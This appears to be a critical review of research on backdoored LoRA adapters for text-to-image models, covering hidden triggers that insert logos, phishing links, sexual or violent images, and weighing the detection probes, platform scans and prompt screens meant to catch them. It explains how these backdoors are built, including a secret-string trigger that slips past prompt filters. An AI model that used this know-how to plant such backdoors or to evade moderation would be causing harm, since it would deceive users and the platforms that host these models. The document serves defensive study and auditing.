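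Lyu and colleagues report that the adapters still produced their advertised styles without noticeable damage. Quality was similar across the six styles, with FID values around 30 and CLIP scores between 28.6 and 31.6. But they give no values for benign style adapters, so we can't tell from these scores whether the backdoor left quality unchanged.

"High-quality" would affect many more people than "cool car", so it would not stay secret for long. If one prompt in ten contains the phrase, a user who generates 20 pictures would see the payload about 1.6 times on average (20 × 0.1 × 0.81). If the payload were violent or sexual, users would probably complain soon after the release.

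A moderator can also add stock phrases like "high-quality" to a few test prompts, which takes almost no effort. With a success rate of 81 percent, a single picture generated with the trigger would expose the backdoor about four times out of five.

### The similarity probe

Moving an embedding leaves a trace that an inspector can measure without generating any pictures. In the base model, "car" and "cool car" have similar embeddings. After the attack, "cool car" lies close to "cat", so its similarity to "car" must fall. Lyu and colleagues turn this into a check that they call systematic semantic probing. The inspector measures the similarity of a pair of phrases in the base model, measures it again with the adapter loaded, and calculates the drop:

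drop = s("car", "cool car") − s′("car", "cool car")

Here s is the similarity in the base model and s′ is the similarity with the adapter. A harmless adapter shifts meanings slightly because it has learned about cars, but it shifts "car" and "cool car" together. In the team's test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the benign adapter stayed close to the base model, while the backdoored adapter's similarity suddenly collapsed at the word "cool", both in the text encoder and inside the U-Net.

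An attacker can't easily remove this trace, because the attack works by moving the embedding, and that movement causes the trace. But the size of the drop depends on the payload. Cats, dogs and planes are quite far from cars in meaning. If "cool car" instead produced one particular brand of car, the embedding would need to move only a short distance, and the drop might look like the drift of a harmless adapter. The team did not test such a payload.

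The text-encoder part of the probe also requires an adapter that changes the text encoder. An adapter that changes only the U-Net leaves every embedding as it was in the base model, so the drop is zero for all phrases. The inspector would then have to rely on measurements inside the U-Net, which take more work.

The main limitation is that someone has to guess which pairs to compare, just as a tester has to guess which prompts to try. Lyu and colleagues expect attackers to prefer common words, so they recommend testing the everyday vocabulary around the adapter's main subject. Pairing 1,000 common adjectives with one activation word requires 1,000 comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. Allowing two adjectives in a row raises the number to about a million. Someone also has to guess the trigger's form, since "high-quality" in a style prompt is not an adjective directly before the subject.

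*When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* describes a distortion of related meanings that could also produce a smaller drop for a phrase such as "stylish car", so a guess close to the trigger might be enough. Nobody has tested the probe this way. Liu and Zhang later avoided guessing by scanning the text encoder's whole vocabulary.

Lyu and colleagues propose no threshold for a suspicious drop and report no false alarm rate. A platform would need both before using the probe, because a legitimate adapter can also give an ordinary word a new meaning. An adapter for a cartoon character named Cloud, for example, should move "cloud" away from the weather. In such cases, the inspector can check whether the page lists the word, then generate a few pictures with the suspicious phrase. Even an imperfect probe helps, because it reduces an enormous number of possible prompts to a short list.

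### How well the results hold up

Errors by the AI judge are a minor concern in the object experiment, because a cat looks nothing like a car and a few misjudged images could not raise the rate from 5 percent to 99.8 percent.

The small number of triggers is a more serious limitation. The 15,000 triggered images for Stable Diffusion 1.5 give a precise success rate for three payloads, but every image uses the subject "car" and the trigger "cool". More images with the same phrase would not show how well the method works with "old house" or "happy dog". The style experiments add a second trigger and more subjects, but their success rates are lower.

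Liu and Zhang provide some independent evidence that the method works more widely. They trained 240 adapters with MasqLoRA, half for objects and half for styles, using six triggers and six payloads. They checked that the adapters generated both normal and backdoor images well, but did not publish success rates. In adapters from several attacks, they also found that most words close to the trigger could set off the payload too, so users might activate such a backdoor by accident more often than if only the exact phrase worked.

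*LoRango* (2026), which presents a rival attack that needs two adapters loaded together, reports a lower rate for MasqLoRA on SDXL, at 90.3 percent over 3,000 images against the 99.6 percent reported by Lyu and colleagues. The ratio of payload to original subject was also lower, at 1.12 against 1.42. Chance alone can't explain a nine-point gap over that many images. However, *LoRango* notes that the attacks in its comparison use different trigger protocols, so the two rates do not measure exactly the same thing.

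Another reason for caution is that the CLIP score and adapter size *LoRango* lists for MasqLoRA match the original paper to the last digit, which suggests they were copied, not measured again. The success rate differs and presumably comes from a new test. The *LoRango* team also had an interest in a lower figure for a competitor, just as Lyu and colleagues had an interest in a high one. In both results, the backdoor works in at least nine out of ten cases on SDXL.

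The attack did much worse on newer models. *LoRango* reports success in 20 percent of images on Stable Diffusion 3 and 25 percent on Flux, against 90 percent on SDXL in the same test. Each figure comes from only 20 images, so the true rate on Stable Diffusion 3 could plausibly be between 8 and 42 percent, but the drop from SDXL is too large to be due to chance. Both newer models use a second kind of text encoder, T5, as well as CLIP, so moving an embedding in CLIP may no longer be enough to determine the picture. The rates may also be low because the team did not tune MasqLoRA for these models, since Lyu and colleagues had designed and tested it only for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL.

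## Everyday words and secret keys in altered copies of popular adapters

Chen and colleagues tested ordinary words and secret strings as triggers in the same experiment. In some of their adapters, any user who types "sportswear" gets a picture with a Nike logo. In others, users who know the secret string "pwd=123" can use it to produce sexual images. The team calls the attack PoisonLoRA, its ordinary-word version concept hijacking, and its secret-string version task injection.

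The team made its poisoned adapters by altering copies of seven popular adapters from Civitai, with styles ranging from thick oil paint to black-and-white manga. The oil-paint adapter has 1.1 million downloads. If a copy produces images as good as the original's, people have the same reasons to download it.

### Who types the trigger and who is harmed

Concept hijacking targets ordinary users. Besides the logo, the team tested a phishing link, the address of a fraudulent website. When the prompt contains the common word "sexy", the address appears in the picture like a watermark. Victims can't click it and would have to type it into a browser, which probably limits the damage. A logo, by contrast, works as advertising as soon as someone sees the picture.

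In task injection, the person who types the trigger wants the payload. The team used one string for sexual content and another for gore. They suggest that an attacker could sell the string to customers or use it to damage a platform's reputation. A secret trigger adds little on a private computer, where people can load a model that generates such content without one. It is more useful on a hosted service that blocks prompts with prohibited words, since "pwd=123" contains none. The images then harm the service and people who come across them, rather than the person who typed the string.

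| | Concept hijacking | Task injection |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ordinary word | Secret string |
| Who types it | Any user, by chance | The attacker, or someone who has the string |
| Who is harmed | The user and anyone who sees the picture | The hosting service and unwilling viewers |
| What a tester sees | The payload, after trying the right word | Ordinary pictures, unless the tester has the string |
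| Innocent explanation | Plausible for a logo, weak for a link | Weak, once someone has found the string |

### How the adapter holds the hidden link

Liu and Zhang note that both attacks change only the U-Net. The text-encoder part of the similarity probe for "cool car" would therefore find nothing.

Task injection changes how cross-attention responds to the secret string. In the altered adapter, the string has nearly the same keys and values as a prohibited term would have. If K and V are the keys and values with the original adapter, and K′ and V′ those with the altered copy, then

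K′(secret string) ≈ K(prohibited term) and V′(secret string) ≈ V(prohibited term)

while for other prompts, including those with the activation word, K′ ≈ K and V′ ≈ V. The U-Net then draws what it would have drawn for the prohibited term, although that term never appears in the prompt.

The team needed no pictures for this, because the backdoor relies on content that the model can already draw. If the base model had never learned to draw such content, the secret string presumably couldn't produce it. Because the attack edits an existing adapter, anyone who has the original should be able to isolate the edit by subtracting the original's weight changes from the copy's.

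The base model has never seen a made-up web address, so the adapter has to store it. For concept hijacking, the team therefore trained a new adapter to imitate the original on normal prompts and add the logo or link when the trigger word appears. Subtracting the original from the new adapter is less informative in this case, because two separately trained adapters differ in many places even if both are harmless.

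The choice of trigger also affects how well an adapter can distinguish it from other words. "Sportswear" has close neighbours, such as "tracksuit", that ordinary users also type. A random string should be easier to isolate, but the evidence is mixed. When Liu and Zhang applied task injection to two newer image models with the string "pass=9071", the adapter also responded unusually strongly to more than 900 neighbouring tokens. In other adapters, they found that most fragments of a longer trigger could activate the payload by themselves. A backdoor with a long secret trigger may therefore be easier to activate by accident than the trigger's length suggests.

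### Success rates

The main experiment covered 20 poisoned adapters, five for each of the four payloads, with 500 images per setting. The base model was DreamShaper, a popular community model built on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

According to the paper's appendix, two specialised models replaced GPT-4o as the judge for sexual content and gore. Human reviewers rechecked the rejected images but only skimmed the accepted ones, so their corrections were more likely to raise a success rate than to lower it. The effect is probably small, because the automatic judges produced few false alarms.

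The table gives the range over the five adapters, with the average in brackets.

| Payload | Trigger with activation word | Trigger alone |
|---|---|---|
| Brand logo | 91.2–96.4% (92.7%) | 90.6–93.7% (91.7%) |
| Phishing link | 86.4–97.8% (93.4%) | 10.8–88.6% (60.8%) |
| Sexual content | 47.8–96.6% (81.1%) | 84.8–99.2% (88.9%) |
| Gore | 28.4–98.8% (75.4%) | 90.0–100% (97.0%) |

The relevant figure is in the first column for the logo and the link, and in the second for sexual content and gore. These figures average 93 percent across the 20 adapters. Seven adapters exceed 97 percent and five fall below 90.

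The abstract overstates the results when it reports a success rate of "approximately 100%" on Civitai and LibLib across four scenarios. The team tested only the logo and the link on the two sites, whose rules prohibit the other payloads, and success there ranged from 77 to 100 percent. Many of the individual platform tests came close to 100 percent, but the main experiment did not.

The activation word had opposite effects in the two attacks. One phishing adapter drew the link in 97.8 percent of images when the prompt included the activation word and 10.8 percent when it did not, probably because the adapter had learned the link together with the advertised style. A tester who tries suspicious words without the activation word could easily miss this backdoor. With secret strings, the activation word tended to weaken the payload, and on the manga adapter it reduced the share of images with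 gore from 98 to 28.4 percent. The advertised style may compete with the payload, or the automatic judge may be worse at recognising gore in black-and-white line drawings.

The brand figures also include logos that the attack did not cause. DreamShaper without any adapter drew a Nike logo for "sportswear" in 13.8 percent of 500 images, and the five benign adapters did so in 4.4 to 11 percent. Subtracting each benign adapter's own rate still leaves an increase of 80 to 92 percentage points.

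Each payload had only one trigger in these tests, so the rates are weak evidence of how well other words would work. Liu and Zhang provide some evidence that the attacks work with more than one trigger. They built 120 adapters for each of the two attacks, using six triggers and six payloads, and confirmed that the backdoors worked, but they published no success rates.

### Accidental activation depends on the adapter's strength

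Without the trigger, the payload appeared in 0 to 6 percent of images, after subtracting the benign adapter's rate. Gore never appeared by accident. The phishing link appeared in 2 percent of images when the prompt contained the activation word, and in none otherwise. The rates for the logo and the sexual images reached 6 percent on some adapters.

A difference of a few points means little in samples this small. In a related test, the accidental rate for the logo was −4 percent on two adapters at reduced strength, which means the benign adapter drew the logo more often than the poisoned one. The prompts were also everyday captions and included no near misses such as "tracksuit" or "pwd", so the figures do not measure how often words close to the trigger would set off the payload.

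All these rates are for adapters at strength 1. Users often choose other strengths, and for phishing links, changing the strength completely changed the result. The figures below are for the manga adapter.

| Strength | Attack success rate | Accidental activation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 4% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 66% |

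The test apparently used only about 50 images per strength setting, and its 98 percent at full strength is well above the 86.4 percent in the main experiment, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the pattern is clear. A user who sets the strength to 0.7 would not see the link even after typing the trigger, while a user who sets it to 1.5 would see it in most pictures without the trigger. An adapter in a fantasy-art style behaved similarly, producing the link without the trigger 40 percent of the time at a strength of 1.3.

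This suggests that a tester could easily check an adapter without guessing the trigger, by turning it up well past its normal strength and generating some ordinary pictures. The check would not catch everything. On the oil-paint adapter, the accidental rate at a strength of 1.2 was 18 percent, so a tester would need more than a few pictures. The accidental rate stayed at or below 10 percent for the logo and 6 percent for gore at every strength.

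Lowering the adapter's strength doesn't reliably protect users either. At a strength of 0.5, the logo still appeared in 32 to 54 percent of triggered images. The uploader also chooses which strength the adapter's page recommends.

### When a logo looks like a quirk of the model

A user who asks for sportswear and gets a Nike logo may not suspect a backdoor, because image models often add brands on their own. *CIDER* (2025) describes leading models that frequently draw the logos of dominant companies for generic prompts. The tendency may be growing. In *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025), which used prompts describing branded products by name or by typical features, the average score for visible brand features was 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.62 for SDXL and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Because the prompts described branded products, these scores do not measure how often ordinary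 users see logos.

A tester can check the excuse by generating the same prompt with and without the adapter. DreamShaper alone produces the logo 13.8 percent of the time, so it would put the logo in five out of five pictures about once in 20,000 attempts. With an adapter that succeeds 92 percent of the time, this would happen about two times in three. Five pictures are usually enough to show that the adapter is responsible, but only if the tester thinks to include "sportswear" in the prompt.

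Intent is harder to show. The uploader can say that the training pictures happened to contain a lot of Nike clothing. The uploader may even be a victim. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a scenario in which an attacker hides logos in a shared collection of pictures and other people unknowingly train their models on it. Human reviewers and GPT-4o rarely noticed the altered pictures. When every training picture contained the logo, the resulting SDXL adapters drew it in about 40 to 45 percent of images, without any trigger in the prompt.

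This excuse is less convincing for a phishing link. Benign adapters never drew the link in tests by Chen and colleagues, and if a readable web address appears with one particular word, someone almost certainly planted it, though not necessarily the uploader.

An attacker who uses a secret string as the trigger needs no excuse until the string leaks, because ordinary users see nothing unusual to report. Once an inspector has the string, the case against the adapter is strong, because "pwd=123" has no meaning that could explain sexual images, and the benign adapters produced none. But the inspector still has to show who added the backdoor, since anyone can alter someone else's adapter and upload the copy.

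### Whether people notice the altered copy

Chen and colleagues also ran an online survey, with 1,200 valid responses, to find out whether the copies look different from the originals in normal use. Participants saw two pictures side by side in random order, one from a benign adapter and one from its poisoned copy. Both came from the same prompt, which combined the activation words with "a man playing soccer". The researchers told participants to ignore the content and rate how similar the styles were, from 0 (completely different) to 10 (the same style).

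For comparison, some participants rated the similarity of two pictures from the same benign adapter, giving an average score of 8.13. The five copies with a hidden logo averaged 8.7, and the five with a hidden phishing link averaged 7.7. The copies were therefore about as similar to the originals as two pictures from one adapter are to each other. Since the logo pairs scored higher than the benign pairs, differences of half a point are probably due to the choice of pictures.

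The survey supports the claim that the copies keep the advertised style, but it does not show that users would overlook the payload. The prompt contained neither "sportswear" nor "sexy", and participants rated only the style. The pictures came from Civitai's image generator, so the survey could not include the adapters with sexual or violent payloads.

In a second test, people chose the better-looking of two pictures without knowing which adapter had made them. The poisoned copies won between 40 and 60 percent of the comparisons, with ties counted as half a win. Every win rate is a multiple of five percent, which suggests only 10 or 20 comparisons per adapter, too few to rule out a moderate difference in quality.

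For task injection, the only evidence comes from automatic measures, which show a larger change. On prompts without a trigger or activation word, the LPIPS difference between original and copy averaged 0.46 for sexual content and gore, 0.40 for phishing links, and 0.35 for logos. Two pictures made by the same benign adapter from different starting noise differed by 0.47, so the secret-string edit changed ordinary pictures about as much as new starting noise would. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the lack of training pictures. Someone who downloads only the copy would not notice it because they have no original to compare it with.

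### Whether the comparison with earlier attacks is fair

Chen and colleagues report that none of the earlier attacks they tried exceeded 7.4 percent on any payload, while PoisonLoRA reached between 87.4 and 97.2 percent. The 7.4 percent comes from the brand test, where benign adapters drew the logo about as often, so it is not evidence of even a weak backdoor. Every earlier attack scored zero for phishing links and gore.

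The small amount of training data explains much of this. Each earlier method had to learn from 50 pictures, 10 of them poisoned. The team points out that this 20 percent share is much higher than in the original experiments. But ten pictures are very few for methods designed for large datasets, and the attack scenario doesn't limit a real attacker to 50 pictures.

*VillanDiffusion* had a success rate of between 0 and 7.2 percent here, although two other teams had measured rates above 90 percent. Liu and Zhang built 120 adapters with its original settings and confirmed that they worked. They also note that the method uses much more training data than ordinary adapters do.

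Several of the other methods were also tested far from the settings they were designed for. LoRATK was designed to attack language models. The personalisation attack by Huang and colleagues had worked best when it added a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary, but the comparison allowed changes only through a LoRA adapter, which ruled out that version. For sexual content and gore, the earlier methods had to learn the payload from a few pictures, while task injection used what the model had already learned.

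Lyu and colleagues also found that ordinary training on poisoned data does not produce a good backdoor in an adapter, which seems to support the low scores. However, they were trying to make the adapter draw a cat when the prompt asked for a car. A logo on a shirt does not contradict the word "sportswear", so an adapter trained to add one has less to unlearn.

Jang and colleagues tested this easier kind of payload on a larger image set, and plain training worked much better. With 10 to 25 percent of the images poisoned, the hidden logo appeared in 61 to 78.5 percent of their SDXL adapters' outputs when the trigger was the word "backpack", and in 51.5 to 65 percent when it was the stock phrase "4K, high quality". With only 1 percent poisoned, the rates fell to 8.5 and 6.5 percent, about as low as those of the earlier attacks in the PoisonLoRA comparison.

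The comparison is therefore a reasonable test of which methods work with very little data, and PoisonLoRA clearly does best. But the comparison does not show that the earlier attacks fail in adapters generally. An inspector who treated the 7.4 percent as a general result might look only for PoisonLoRA and miss simpler attacks that work well with a few hundred more pictures.

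## What model pages, trigger lists and platform checks show

An adapter's page on Civitai or Hugging Face shows what the uploader supplied, along with download counts and the results of the site's own checks. Those checks look for malware, copied files, and prohibited text or pictures. None of the checks described below tests how an adapter responds to words that its page doesn't list.

### What the uploader supplies

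Uploaders publish an adapter on Hugging Face by filling in a form with a display name, the base model, a description, the activation words and some example images. Civitai's pages hold much the same information. Civitai's programmer reference, *Model versions*, includes an activation-word field that can be empty. Its example release, which has 215,627 downloads, lists no activation words and has no description of its own. That release is a full model, which needs no activation word, but adapters use the same fields.

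An empty trigger list does not rule out a backdoor. According to *writing a good description for your lora*, a guide by a Civitai user, uploaders who want to list activation words first have to deselect the option "This version doesn't require any trigger words". That option means only that the advertised style appears without a special word, so some word could still trigger a backdoor. A list with one entry also doesn't show whether other words have special effects.

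The uploader also names the base model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that the links to a base model and to training datasets come from metadata the uploader writes. A badly wrong entry is easy to notice, because an adapter for SDXL contains matrices of different sizes from one for Stable Diffusion 1.5. But matrix sizes do not distinguish Stable Diffusion 1.5 from DreamShaper, which is built on it, and an inspector needs the correct base model to compare it with the adapter.

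Users rarely see the training pictures. According to Civitai's *Models*, uploaders can mark files as non-public, and the site may omit training data from its listings. For adapters trained on its own service, Civitai could in principle check whether the captions match the pictures, since both passed through its computers, but an attacker can avoid this by training elsewhere.

The adapter file can also contain clues. Most adapters today use the safetensors format, which stores the matrices as numbers after a short header listing each one's name, size and position. Training programs often add the tags from the training captions to this header, along with how often each one occurred. Chen and colleagues took candidate words from these tag counts when they searched for triggers, because they expect attackers to keep the training tags or change them only slightly. If someone trained a hidden logo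 under the tag "sportswear" and left the header alone, anyone could find the word there without generating an image.

However, the uploader can edit or delete this text, so a clean header is no evidence that the adapter is safe. *LoRa Model and Metadata Modification*, an article by another Civitai user, describes two online tools for handling a mismatch between a renamed adapter and the activation word stored inside its file. An attack that edits the weights directly without training pictures, such as the secret-string attack by Chen and colleagues, produces no new tags.

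The table summarises who controls each part of a Civitai page and its file.

| Item | Who supplies it | What the site checks | Can the uploader change it or leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Uploader | Prohibited text | Yes |
| Preview images | Uploader | Prohibited content | Chooses which pictures to show |
| Activation words | Uploader | No documented check against the adapter's behaviour | Yes |
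| Base model | Uploader | No documented check against the weights | Can enter the wrong one |
| Training metadata in the file | Training software | No documented check | Yes, with ordinary tools |
| File hashes and scan results | Civitai | Produced by its own checks | No |
| Downloads and ratings | Other users | Counted by Civitai | Not directly |

Ratings and comments on a model page could reveal a backdoor that other users have triggered. The model in Civitai's example has 79,272 positive ratings, 202 negative ones and 1,931 comments. A user might have described the payload in one of those comments if the trigger is an everyday word. But if the trigger is a secret string, users have seen only ordinary pictures, so even thousands of honest positive ratings are no evidence against a backdoor.

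### What model cards were meant to add

Before adapters became popular, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues had proposed a fuller kind of documentation in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Every released model would come with a short document describing its intended uses, training and evaluation data, test results under different conditions, and known limits. Hugging Face took the name "model cards" for its model pages from this proposal.

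Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has separate entries for who developed a model and who shared it. That distinction would be useful for an altered copy of a popular adapter, because the uploader did not make the original style. The short upload form for adapters has no fields for these names, training data or test results.

Even a complete model card would offer limited protection. Cards help honest developers disclose limitations they know about, but an uploader hiding a backdoor can fill in every field and report real test results for ordinary prompts.

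### Malware scans and safe file formats

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file with the antivirus program ClamAV each time someone changes a repository, and warns users if it finds an unsafe file. Civitai also has a ClamAV check for model files, documented in *ModelClamScan*.

A second check looks for program code in model files. Many older models use a format called pickle, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that loading such a file can run any code an attacker has put into it. The site therefore lists the outside functions each pickle file uses. A normal model file needs a few functions to rebuild its matrices, so a function that deletes files or opens a network connection would stand out. Because code in a model file is not always malicious, Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a tool from the security company JFrog that analyses the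 code it finds to reduce false alarms.

Safetensors avoids the problem because it stores only matrices and text, so loading a file cannot run code. Some sites also restrict the older pickle format. Arc en Ciel, a smaller sharing site, says in *Trust* that it checks whether each file has the structure its format requires and blocks pickle files from normal delivery.

These checks are also common beyond hobbyist sites. GCHQ's *Overview* describes Bailo, the British intelligence agency's platform for managing AI models. Bailo comes with two optional scanners, ClamAV for malware and ModelScan for unsafe code in models.

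None of these scans would distinguish the "cool car" adapter from a harmless one. Both files have the expected structure, and the format does not restrict which numbers the matrices contain. The cat appears only when the model generates a picture, and malware scanners do not run the model.

Civitai records a passed malware scan as "Success", Hugging Face marks the file "ok", and Arc en Ciel uses "CLEAN". Each label is correct about malware, but a user could easily think it also covers how the adapter behaves.

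### Duplicate matching

Chen and colleagues found that Civitai and LibLib both identify copied files by their hashes, to prevent people from reposting other people's work rather than for safety. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but under a method such as SHA-256, changing a single number in a file gives it an entirely different one. The check therefore treats an altered copy of a popular adapter as an original upload.

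Civitai also uses hashes to block models it knows to be harmful. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) describes the process, based on what Civitai told Thorn, an organisation that fights child sexual abuse. When the site confirms that a reported model is harmful, it removes the model, adds its hash to a list, and automatically blocks later uploads of the same file. It also searches its existing collection every day for files on the list. The same system could stop a backdoored adapter from being uploaded again, but only after someone had identified it and only if the file was unchanged.

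Hashes are more useful for checking where a file came from. Anyone can submit a hash to Civitai and find the published release it belongs to. Someone who gets a well-known adapter from another site can therefore check whether the file is identical to the one on its creator's page. If there is no match, the file may have been altered, but Civitai may also have unpublished the release, or somebody may have saved the file again with different metadata. A match rules out later tampering but not a backdoor in the original.

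### Text and image moderation

In November 2025, Civitai described its moderation in a post called *From Regex to Real-Time*. The site scans prompts, model descriptions, comments and usernames. It classifies both uploaded and generated images, looks for celebrities, and checks for child abuse material with Thorn's help. Users also contribute millions of image ratings each month through a moderation game. The post does not mention inspecting adapter weights.

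Image moderation can catch a payload only if the payload breaks the site's rules and appears in an image that passes through the site. A sexual or violent payload might trip the filter when someone uses Civitai's online generator, but a Nike logo on a shirt or a cat in place of a car breaks no rule. The filter doesn't protect people who run the adapter on their own computers.

Filters also make mistakes. Civitai told Thorn that its detectors for minors and for sexual or mature content were between 75 and 80 percent accurate, and that people review the images the detectors flag. A flagged image does not by itself show that a particular adapter caused it, because it could also come from the prompt, the base model or another adapter.

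The most relevant check for backdoors would be to run each new adapter and examine the images it produces. Portnoff reports that Civitai did not yet do this for child safety in January 2025. The site reviewed titles, descriptions and images, and considered metadata useful but insufficient for judging a model. It had looked into running uploads on dedicated GPUs with predefined prompts and checking the results automatically, but hardware limits prevented this at full scale. Civitai expected to start a beta version later in 2025. Thorn did not audit Civitai's answers, and the site may have changed its practice since then.

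Such a system would find adapters that openly produce prohibited images, but it would detect a backdoor only if one of its predefined prompts contained the trigger. If the prompts became public, an attacker could choose a trigger that appears in none of them.

User reports draw on more varied prompts than a fixed test does. But Civitai requires people who report a model to prove that it generated the offending content. This rule protects uploaders from false accusations, but it is hard to meet for someone who activated a backdoor by accident. They would need to have saved the image and its settings, and might not know which word triggered the payload.

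### The trial on Civitai and LibLib

Chen and colleagues tested the upload checks by submitting poisoned adapters to both sites. Neither site flagged any of them, and the backdoors worked in the sites' own image generators. The team kept the uploads private and deleted them right after the experiments.

The trial tested only the hidden logo and the phishing link, so it does not show how the sites would treat secret triggers with sexual or violent payloads. The sites might react differently to those, at least when the generator produces a prohibited image.

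Chen and colleagues list results for only ten poisoned adapters on Civitai. But neither site is known to examine weights for backdoors, so a larger trial would probably have the same outcome. A bigger limitation is that the uploads were private and short-lived. Public adapters may receive closer attention, and the team makes no claim about delayed rescans, later moderation or user reports. The trial is therefore evidence that these adapters passed the initial checks, not that they would have stayed online for months.

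The researchers contacted both sites' safety teams twice, with a description of the attacks and working examples. Both sites acknowledged the findings, but neither gave a detailed plan for dealing with them.

### Evidence from real adapters

The trial also cannot show how common backdoored adapters are, because Chen and colleagues made all the poisoned adapters themselves. They mention a pilot in which "benign-looking variants" of popular adapters received more than 100 downloads within 24 hours. These variants were presumably harmless, since the researchers say in their ethics statement that the poisoned uploads were never public. The pilot suggests that people will download an unfamiliar version of a popular adapter, but it is not evidence that users received a backdoor.

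In their attack scenario, Lyu and colleagues assume that the main model-sharing communities generally lack dedicated audits for backdoors in adapters. They don't base this on a survey, but it fits the checks that Civitai and Hugging Face describe.

By January 2025, Civitai had removed 198 models after discovering that they could produce sexual abuse material involving children, and had restored 15 of them with safeguards. These figures do not separate models with hidden triggers from models that produce such material openly, so they do not show how many were backdoored.

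Even a long period without confirmed cases would be only weak evidence that backdoored adapters are rare, because users may not recognise a hidden logo as a payload and may never type a secret trigger string. To estimate how common backdoors are, researchers would have to inspect a large sample of public adapters using a method with known error rates.

### How many test prompts would be enough

A moderator might try to clear an adapter by generating pictures from many ordinary prompts. Suppose that a share p of such prompts contains the trigger, that the trigger always produces the payload, and that the moderator always recognises it. The chance of finding the backdoor with n random prompts is then

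P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of prompts contain the trigger, the chance that all n test prompts miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a trigger that occurs in one prompt out of 10,000, a test with 500 prompts has a 4.9 percent chance of finding it.

| Share of test prompts with the trigger | Chance that 500 prompts find it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | About 300 |
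| 1 in 1,000 | 39.4% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | About 300,000 |

By the same formula, a tester who gets 500 normal pictures can be 95 percent confident only that the trigger occurs in fewer than about one in 170 of the prompts they were sampling from. A test of that size would probably expose a stock phrase such as "high-quality" but could easily miss a less common one like "cool car".

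The share p depends on what the tester types. "Sportswear" is rare among prompts in general but much more common among prompts about athletes, so a test that covers the adapter's likely uses is more efficient than a random one. For "pwd=123", p is practically zero in any collection of ordinary prompts, so testing more of them does not help.

Trying every possible trigger is also impractical. CLIP's 49,408 tokens form about 2.4 billion ordered pairs, and a single graphics processor generating one picture per second would need about 77 years to test each pair once. This search would still miss longer triggers, as well as backdoors that work reliably only when the prompt also contains the activation word.

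These calculations assume that the tester detects the payload every time a prompt contains the trigger. If the payload appears in only 80 percent of triggered images, and an automatic judge recognises 86 percent of those, the chance of detecting it from one triggered prompt falls to about 69 percent. The tester would then need about 43,500 prompts, instead of 30,000, for a 95 percent chance of finding a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

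That judge had been told what to look for, and a moderator who doesn't know the payload has a harder task. A check for nudity will not flag a web address in the corner, and a person looking for violent content may overlook a logo. The moderator has to recognise the payload as something that is not in the prompt and that the base model would not normally add. Doing this properly requires matching pictures from the base model alone, which roughly doubles the number of images.

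### An automated search for triggers

Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this work with a program that looks for suspicious reactions and gradually improves its guesses. The program needs neither the trigger nor the payload. It starts with 20 short prompts made from common nouns and adjectives and from the tags in the adapter's metadata. For each prompt, it generates ten pictures with the base model alone and ten with the adapter, and then calculates a score:

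score = tanh(1.3 · D_base − 1.5 · D_adapter + 1 − S)

D_base and D_adapter measure how much the pictures within each set differ from one another, and S measures how similar the two sets are. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. A prompt scores highly if the adapter produces nearly the same picture every time, the base model's pictures vary, and the two sets differ. The program keeps the best prompts, replaces or recombines some of their words, and repeats the process for 200 rounds.

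The team ran the search on two poisoned copies of a fantasy-art adapter. It took more than 24 hours on a powerful graphics processor and found neither "sportswear" nor "sexy", although both words were in its vocabulary. The best prompt for the logo adapter was "stupid, issue, spare", which produced people in casual street clothes. The best prompt for the phishing adapter was "recovery, beating, statistics", and one picture contained a broken block of text resembling a web address.

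Chen and colleagues regard both results as traces of the backdoor. The text is fairly good evidence, since the prompt contains no request for a web address. The street clothes are much weaker evidence, because ordinary image models often draw people in casual clothes. The scores of about 0.90 for both adapters are also inconclusive. A harmless style adapter is also meant to make its pictures look alike and different from the base model's, so it might score highly too. The team reports no scores for harmless adapters, which a platform would need to set a threshold.

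The search would also have much more trouble finding a secret string such as "pwd=123", because the string isn't a common noun or adjective and an attacker can keep it out of the metadata. Chen and colleagues argue that the search would eventually find the exact trigger with unlimited time, but this is true only if the trigger consists of words in the search vocabulary.

They conclude that the method is too slow for screening every adapter, especially since making one of the tested backdoors took less than half an hour. If searching each adapter takes a graphics processor one day, screening the 261 Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters that appeared on LibLib in one month would keep about nine processors busy, which a large company could afford. Screening the roughly 868,000 adapters reportedly trained on Civitai each month would take about 29,000 processors. Even then, the search would mostly produce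 suspicious pictures for someone to examine, not the trigger itself.

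## Screening prompts for triggers during image generation

The automated search by Chen and colleagues missed the triggers because it relied on guessing them. Prompt screening avoids this by checking the prompts people type. The detection rate is the share of triggered prompts that a screen flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. A screen is useful only if its detection rate is well above its false alarm rate, since flagging one prompt in ten at random would give 10 percent for both.

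### Screens that expect the trigger to take over

In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented what they believe was the first such screen for text-to-image models. It examines the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each token influences each part of the picture. In a normal prompt for a dog on a beach, "dog" and "beach" have different maps, but the team found that the maps of all the tokens became alike when a prompt contained a trigger. They argue that this happens because the trigger has to suppress the other words to force its own picture.

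The simpler of their two tests averages each token's map over 50 denoising steps and calculates

F = (1/L) · Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map of token i, and M̄ is the average map. A low F means the maps are alike, and the screen flags any prompt with F below 2.5. It caught 97.8 percent of prompts with look-alike letters and 95.8 percent of those with *VillanDiffusion* triggers, but about a third of the prompts it flagged in the *VillanDiffusion* test were harmless. A more elaborate screen that learns from examples how the maps vary together produced fewer false alarms on *VillanDiffusion*.

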